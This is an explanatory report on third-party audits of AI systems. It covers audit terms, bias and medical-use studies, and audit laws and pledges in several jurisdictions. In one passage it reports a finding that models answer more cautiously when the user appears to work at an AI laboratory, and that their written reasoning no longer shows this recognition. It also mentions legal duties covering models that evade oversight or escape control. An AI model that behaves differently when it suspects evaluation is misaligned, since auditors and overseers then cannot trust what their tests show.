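# Third-party audits of AI systems: verifying compliance across models, uses and jurisdictions

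## What an outside audit of an AI system checks

In a third-party audit of an AI system, someone independent of both its maker and its users systematically checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. Accountants have long done this for companies' books, and laboratories for consumer goods, but audits of AI are more recent. In 2021, New York City passed the first US law requiring outside audits of hiring software, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms that do such work. Proposals have since multiplied, and by September 2026 they included audits of a single use, private verification organisations that certify models, and outside assessors stationed inside AI companies, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes.

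An AI product is harder to audit than a kettle because it can have several uses and can change after release. Suppose a company, Larkfield, has trained a language model and sells two products built on it. One reads CVs for employers and recommends whom to interview. The other gives health advice to people who type in their symptoms. Larkfield keeps two versions of the model in service because some customers have not yet moved to the newer one, and it sells both products in Illinois, New York City and Germany. Whether Larkfield follows the rules is therefore several questions, since the answer may differ by product, model version and jurisdiction, and much of an auditor's work is keeping those questions separate.

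Larkfield is both a developer (a company that trains a model) and a deployer (a company that uses a model in a product or service). Many firms are only deployers. If a recruitment agency licensed Larkfield's model and built its own screening tool on it, the agency would be a deployer, and Larkfield would hold much of the evidence about the tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, argues that an audit of such a deployer is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

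### Who checks, and what the checking consists of

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, classifies checks by the checker's stake in the product. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product, as when Larkfield's engineers test the CV tool before release. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as when an employer tries the tool on last year's applications before buying it. Consumer groups and regulators protecting consumers also count as second parties, since they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, such as a testing laboratory that neither sells the tool nor hires with it. A consultant who works on Larkfield's behalf and under its control is still a first party.

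AI researchers often use "second party" and "third party" differently from ISO/IEC. *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines a second-party auditor as a contractor and a third-party auditor as one who has no contract with the audited company. The difference has caused at least one public dispute. Academics working as contractors examined the code of pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening, and the company marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the researchers' definition, hardly any audit that relies on confidential records could count as third-party, since developers who open such records typically do so by contract. The ISO/IEC definition suits compliance work better, but it leaves open how independent a paid auditor is.

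Evaluation also needs to be distinguished from verification. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as anything that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. For example, a laboratory evaluates the CV tool by sending it a thousand pairs of applications, identical except for the name, and counting how many pairs get different answers. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. To verify Larkfield's claim that it deletes CVs after ninety days, someone inspects the storage records.

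An audit may draw on both, but it starts from requirements set beforehand, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. For example, an auditor might use test results and records to check whether a tool's interview rates for matched male and female candidates differ by no more than a set margin. Without that margin, the auditor could measure a gap of two percentage points but could not tell whether the tool passes. A requirement is a criterion when it is precise enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same finding.

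Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets its requirements, for instance a certificate for Larkfield's quality-management procedures. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. Certifiers and laboratories can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has examined them and formally recognised them as competent, impartial and consistent in their work. ISO/IEC call all such statements "attestations", but in computer security the word means signed evidence of which software a machine is running.

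### Three things a rule can govern

A rule may concern the model, the system in a particular use, or the company. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. A ban on helping anyone make a nerve agent mostly concerns the model's behaviour, a ban on discriminating between applicants concerns a system in use, and a duty to keep a risk-management process concerns the company's practices. *Auditing large language models* (2023) makes nearly the same division, between "model audits", "application audits" and "governance audits". It argues that all three are necessary and that they give real assurance only when auditors coordinate them. The categories overlap in places, as with training data, which falls under both the company's procedures and the model's properties.

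Good evidence about a model doesn't establish how well people will do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and what the patient should do. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than they did.

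The transcripts help explain the failures. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and users often dropped correct suggestions the model had made. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures, and tests with simulated patients predicted them only weakly. The three models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current models may well be better at getting people to describe their symptoms. A test with real users can measure any improvement, but an exam score can't, because the problems arose in the exchange between user and model.

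A hiring study found a similar effect with no human in the loop. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple tests in which several leading models, instructed not to discriminate, treated matched candidates almost alike. They then added a company name, a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a real employer might. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models were the same in both tests, and only the rest of the system, the text around them, had changed.

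The result also depends on which output an auditor looks at. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned 2,484 CVs into male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short written recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men in both of the recruiter roles the researchers assigned, by about 1% to 2.8%. Part of this gap is explained by a difference in wording between the versions, which used "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The job lists tilted men only slightly towards management. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found that interview decisions leaned towards women. Together, the studies suggest that two careful auditors could report opposite biases in the same product if one examined interviews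 and the other examined pay.

A clean finding about a product also doesn't show that the model inside it is safe. A filter may keep a troublesome model in check inside Larkfield's health assistant, so an agency that licenses the model without the filter can't rely on an audit of the assistant. Audits of a company can suffer from what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. Larkfield's main CV tool might pass while a special build for one large customer runs with looser settings that nobody showed the auditor. The company's public interface might be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored on a poorly secured server.

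Good procedures do not guarantee good results. *Auditing large language models* acknowledges that governance audits address problems such as discrimination and misinformation only indirectly. The rubric in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) therefore covers both the process a company followed and the quality of the outcome.

### Why bring in outsiders, and why doubt them

Larkfield could do all of this itself, and its staff know the product better than any outside auditor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. The usual argument for outside audits starts with incentives, because the company that decides whether a release is safe enough also earns money from it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA quotes a commenter who called letting developers certify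 their own software "a clear conflict of interest". Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's certification of its own work.

Conflict of interest alone might only justify making companies publish more, but there are two other reasons not to rely on publication. Some of the relevant facts should stay confidential, because companies have trade secrets to protect and details of how a safeguard works help people get round it. Also, most people who depend on the answer could not interpret the facts. An employer choosing a CV tool, for example, has no use for a training log. An auditor can read the confidential material, judge it and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and identified safety problems that developers then fixed. This is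 some evidence that outside testing finds faults, but it is weaker support for outside certificates that no serious faults remain.

The sceptics' case is strongest against certificates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 after about a year of testing, judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Both the methods and the models have advanced since then. In September 2026 the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of a leading model involves. The article also described work from August by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which found that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on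 average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. An auditor's tests may therefore not show how a model behaves with other users, and the written reasoning of newer models no longer reveals that they have recognised the person.

This objection seriously weakens a general verdict of "safe" but does much less damage to narrower findings. An auditor can establish without a mature science of AI safety that Larkfield ran the bias test it advertised, or that interview rates for two sets of matched CVs stay within a stated margin under stated conditions. But narrow audits can also achieve too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that the New York City law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. *Auditing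 large language models* likewise argues that compliance checks alone are probably not enough for models with so many uses, and proposes adding open-ended searches for risk. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for decades, which they call the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud, which is more than the auditor has promised.

### How the checks multiply

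Larkfield has two versions of its model, two uses and three jurisdictions, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations that could be checked for compliance. Some may not require an audit, but an auditor cannot assume that the answer for one combination holds for another.

An audit of one version of a model may not apply to the next, because bias can change direction between releases. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having distinctively Black or White names. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White-named applicants more often, by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black-named applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap.

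An audit has to consider where a system is used, because the rules differ between places and the system's behaviour may too. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that one deployed system responded differently depending on the language of the request, so results from English-speaking users in Illinois may not hold for German users.

Twelve findings need not mean twelve audits from scratch, because some evidence serves several combinations. If the products run in English in the two American jurisdictions and in German in Germany, and are otherwise the same everywhere, the smallest workable set looks like this:

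| Evidence or finding | Varies with | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's company-wide practices | nothing in this example | 1 |
| Behaviour of the model | version | 2 |
| Behaviour of the system in use | version, use, language | 8 |
| Finding of compliance | version, use, jurisdiction | 12 |

The real number could be higher. For instance, if two jurisdictions define the protected groups differently, one set of English-language bias tests would no longer work for both. Each new version that Larkfield deploys also adds six findings, so a company that releases quarterly would add 24 a year.

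## Where the law or a public commitment requires an outside audit

The law currently requires an outside auditor for only a few of the twelve possible findings about Larkfield. New York City's rule on hiring software applies to both versions of the CV tool there. In Germany, the health assistant may need approval from an outside body if it counts as a medical device. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the three places requires Larkfield to have the underlying model audited.

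Legislators have begun to require outside audits, mostly to address catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, and the EU's AI Act will require an outside body to assess some high-risk systems from December 2027. Several other measures could be mistaken for audit mandates. California has passed legislation on auditors that doesn't require anyone to hire one, Virginia has ordered a study, and six American companies have made a promise to the White House.

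| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | What an outsider checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | enacted, audit duty not yet applying | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | compliance with the developer's own framework and with publication duties | yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | enacted, ban not yet applying | auditors | no audit required | registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
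| California, SB 813 | enacted | a state agency, and auditors who want a state designation | no audit required | designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia, HB 797 | in force | a legislative commission | no audit required | study due by 1 November 2026 |
| New York, Senate bill 10373 | bill, introduced May 2026 | large frontier developers | compliance with the framework, redactions, public statements | yearly, once in force |
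| White House accord | voluntary | six companies | left open | auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | enacted, not yet applying | providers that have not fully applied recognised standards | quality management and technical documentation | before sale, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | enacted, not yet applying | makers of products that already need an outside assessment | the product, including its AI | before sale, from 2 August 2028 |
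| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | voluntary, in operation | signatories with the most capable models | the model's behaviour | before release, with exceptions |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | in force, with transition periods | providers of high-risk systems on a government list | conformity with technical requirements | before use |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | in force | providers of high-impact AI | safety and reliability, encouraged only | before use |
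| China, personal-data audit rules | in force | holders of data on more than 10 million people | data handling, by insiders or outsiders | at least every two years |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audit. All three require developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees the audit as part of a wider shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

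A developer must hire an auditor if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield had $400 million in revenue, it would not need an audit, however capable its model, but if a company with $200 million in revenue bought it, the group would exceed the revenue threshold. A recruitment agency that only licenses the model has no duty to hire an auditor, whatever its size. Computing operations are only a proxy for what a model can do, so a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

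The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks and publication. A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, among them:

- how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does then
- how it uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
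- how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including a model that gets round oversight.

The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

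The audit covers only catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore does not cover bias in Larkfield's CV tool or poor medical advice, even if that advice harmed thousands of people one at a time.

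Even within that band, the Act prescribes topics but largely lets the developer set the standard for each. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous task, but sets the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it soon. An auditor could truthfully report that Larkfield complied. The main protection is that the framework and any justification for weakening it are public, so critics can read them. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Both protections help against a framework that is visibly weak or dishonest, but they help less against one so vague that the developer can't violate it.

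The audit does not cover some of the developer's duties. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also leave staff free to report dangers. Those duties are in other sections of the Act, so an auditor who examined only what Section 10 requires would review the developer's plans for handling incidents but would not check whether it had reported every reportable incident to the state.

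The auditor's report must contain seven things:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
2. any material deviations, with the reasons for them and any recommendations
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties
4. the names of those who worked on the audit
5. how the auditor managed conflicts of interest, and any that its staff had
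6. the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The word "substantially" lets the auditor pass a developer with small lapses, and the Act doesn't define how small they must be. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

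The first reports from the annual audits under the Illinois Act could be published well into 2028 or later. A developer must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first crosses both thresholds if that is later, but Section 10 sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have almost no record of compliance with it to examine. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state identifying their owners and contacts, but no auditor checks it.

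A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the text that one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly sent to the other, sets the same maximums for five violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, going without an audit, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to worry developers. A bad audit report may worry them more, because it goes to the Attorney General and most of it becomes public.

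### California, New York and Virginia

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", private auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set rules for how auditors apply, what qualifies them, and when they lose the designation. Under the final text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), nobody needs to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the scheme voluntary.

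Earlier versions would have done more. The first one described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models and applications. If someone sued over an injury, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. Legislators later dropped the presumption and proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to a July 2026 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the bill at that point still had the commission writing two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for going well beyond them. A later version dropped the commission too.

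The remaining reward is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Larkfield might still buy an audit to strengthen its position in court or to reassure customers, but it could not count on the audit to defeat a claim. A company that expected a bad result could also choose not to ask for an audit.

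From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This is narrower than the ban on unregistered firms conducting AI audits that the campaign group Transparency Coalition describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A firm that audited the CV tool's controls against California's discrimination law would need to register, but a laboratory that measured how well Larkfield's model writes poetry would not.

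An earlier draft covered only audits required by state statute and would have taken effect in 2027. Legislators then widened the definition to include voluntary compliance audits, which matters because the state so far has no general audit mandate for AI. The registered auditor's report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but the audited company takes on no new duty.

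New York is closer to Illinois in what its legislators have proposed, though not in what they have enacted. The state's RAISE Act requires frameworks and disclosure from large frontier developers but no audit. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on 15 May 2026 to add one, and its text on the site of the New York State Senate (2026) differs from the Illinois Act in ways that would make the audit more searching. The auditor, or "third party verifier", would report each year on four matters:

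- whether the developer followed its framework, with any instances where it did not
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can judge compliance properly
- whether the developer's redactions in published documents were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk contradict the auditor's findings.

The second item addresses the weakness of the Illinois audit. If Larkfield promised "appropriate testing" before release, an Illinois auditor could probably find substantial compliance after almost any testing. A New York verifier would also have to point out that the promise was too vague to check. But the verifier could not make Larkfield write a better promise, so a clear but undemanding framework would pass in New York too.

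Under the New York bill, the verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and state officials could inspect the full report without redactions. Under the Illinois Act, the developer publishes the summary and officials can ask only for a redacted copy. A New York developer that failed to hire a verifier would face the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million. From 2029, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, supporters will have to introduce it again.

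Virginia has only ordered a study of private AI verification, under a law, HB 797, that licenses nobody and requires no audit. The governor approved it on 8 April 2026, with effect from 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study a framework for organisations that would assess AI against best practice for preventing personal injury and property damage. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a scheme would cost. If it recommends a scheme, it must also examine whether the state could license the organisations. The law set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report. The Transparency Coalition expects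 a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as its supporters hope.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

No federal law requires audits of frontier developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a report in The Next Web that month. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A broad override could remove the Illinois audit mandate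 before the first audit takes place.

In place of legislation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

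The September accord had no dates. The companies added them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX bought earlier in 2026.

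A company has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have no settled standards to audit against. The pledge sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, whatever the auditor later examined. Still, the pledge may lead to outside audits in 2027, a year before Illinois can require any, and could give auditors practice in work that few have done.

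A broken pledge might have some legal consequences. Once the Illinois Act is in effect, a developer that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk could violate the ban on misleading statements. But the ban would punish only the false claim, so a company that hired no auditor and said nothing about it would not be penalized.

### The European Union

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers mostly assess and disclose their own risks. The Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but in most of the uses it lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

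A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. Larkfield's CV tool falls under employment. For employment and six of the other areas, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means Larkfield checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. A regulator may investigate later, but no outsider needs to see the tool before German employers use it.

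Biometric systems, such as those that identify people's faces at a distance or infer their emotions, are the exception among the listed uses. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards recognised by the Commission) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity. If no suitable standards or specifications exist when the duty begins, every provider of such a system will need a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

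The notified body examines the provider's quality-management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. It may get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years and is renewable, and the notified body carries out periodic audits while it is valid.

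For AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the EU law covering the product determines how compliance is assessed. If that law already requires an outside assessment, the AI counts as high-risk and the same assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements. This would apply to Larkfield's health assistant if it counted as a medical device in a class that needs a notified body. Larkfield can therefore sell its CV tool in Germany on its own declaration of compliance but may need a certificate from a notified body for the health assistant, even though both products use the same model.

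A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This could save Larkfield a lot of work if it can plan and document its updates in advance. But replacing the underlying model is harder to describe beforehand than a routine adjustment, and may well trigger a new assessment.

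None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Providers that break their obligations will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €500 million in turnover, both limits come to €15 million, many times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

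General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Its provider must evaluate it and reduce its risks, but the Act does not require the provider to hire an outside evaluator. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own tests.

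The code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed under the code, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number. A company that doesn't sign the code may show compliance by other means. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

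The European Commission can also examine a general-purpose model itself. Article 92 of the Act allows its AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission inspects at its discretion, with no yearly cycle. The advantage of these inspections over every audit described above is that the company can neither choose the examiner nor avoid the examination by declining to sign a commitment.

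### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. A recognised outside body must certify those on a list drawn up by the Prime Minister. For other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

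South Korea encourages outside checks but does not require them. Under its AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must try to obtain safety and reliability certification beforehand. Public bodies that buy such AI are to give priority to certified products. Companies that sell mostly to government therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to seek certification than those that sell only to private customers.

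In China, the state provides the main check on generative AI. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Technical guidance from 2024 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself or commission an outside body. Data protection rules impose a firmer audit duty. Since 1 May 2025, any organisation that handles personal information on more than 10 million people must audit its compliance at least every two years. It may use its own staff, but the authorities can order an outside audit if they find serious risks or after a large data breach. For an AI company, such an audit would cover how it collects and uses people's data, but not most questions about how its model behaves.

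## Choosing an auditor: who is available, who pays and what independence means

Under nearly all of these rules and promises, the audited company picks and pays its auditor. If Larkfield crossed the Illinois thresholds, it could hire whichever firm it liked, provided the firm met a few conditions on competence and conflicts of interest. It would probably have few candidates, because the people who know most about dangerous capabilities in language models have little practice at auditing companies, and audit firms employ few people who understand the models.

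### The candidates

| Candidate | Strongest skill | Usual access | Capacity | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | dangerous or deceptive behaviour in models | confidential, if the developer agrees | small | need developers' goodwill to keep their access |
| Government institutes | security and weapons | unreleased models, mostly by agreement | depends on public budgets | political direction |
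| Accounting and certification firms | records, procedures, controls | confidential, under contract | large, with few AI specialists | fees from the auditee, other services |
| Product-testing laboratories | repeatable tests against a standard | products the maker submits | large for goods, newer to AI | repeat business from makers |
| Insurers | estimating and pricing losses | what applicants disclose | little loss data on AI | premiums, offset by the cost of claims |
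| Academics and journalists | harms nobody thought to look for | public products and records | uneven | grants, jobs, publicity |

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all founded as nonprofits, are the best-known specialist evaluators. METR measures how well models can complete long tasks on their own, Apollo tests models for deception, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Any of them could examine whether Larkfield's model would help with a cyberattack. METR declined payment from AI companies for its early evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that needs access to unreleased models still has a reason not to annoy the companies that supply them.

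Accountants have the opposite strengths. They know how to sample records, interview staff and trace a decision to the person who made it, which is much of what an audit under the Illinois Act requires. They are also moving into technical work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests.

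The Illinois Act allows such combinations. An auditor must have experience of "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Brundage and colleagues also recommend subcontracting and consortia when no single organisation has all the skills. That is probably the most realistic arrangement for the first Illinois audits, though the lead auditor may have to sign off on technical work without being able to judge it fully.

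Product-testing laboratories such as UL Solutions are good at applying the same test consistently to many products. They would suit the CV tool once there is an agreed test for it, but they have less to offer where no standard exists. Larkfield has even fewer auditors to choose from if the health assistant needs a medical-device certificate in Germany, since only a notified body designated for that kind of device can issue one.

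Outsiders can audit an AI system without its maker's permission. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues used a public records request to get the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White ones. The maker disputed the analysis but could not prevent it, because the journalists got the scores from the deployer. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public products and information, which seldom show the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether it left out bad results.

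Many of those who argue for more auditing would also supply it. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, though their proposal states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. These interests are a reason to look closely when they recommend qualifications that their own organisations already have, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

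### The US government's tester and the White House

Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and don't rely on developers' fees, but they do depend on politicians. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources are two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

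A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a more formal plan by the administration to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

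Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Neither story gives an example. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened a result. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped.

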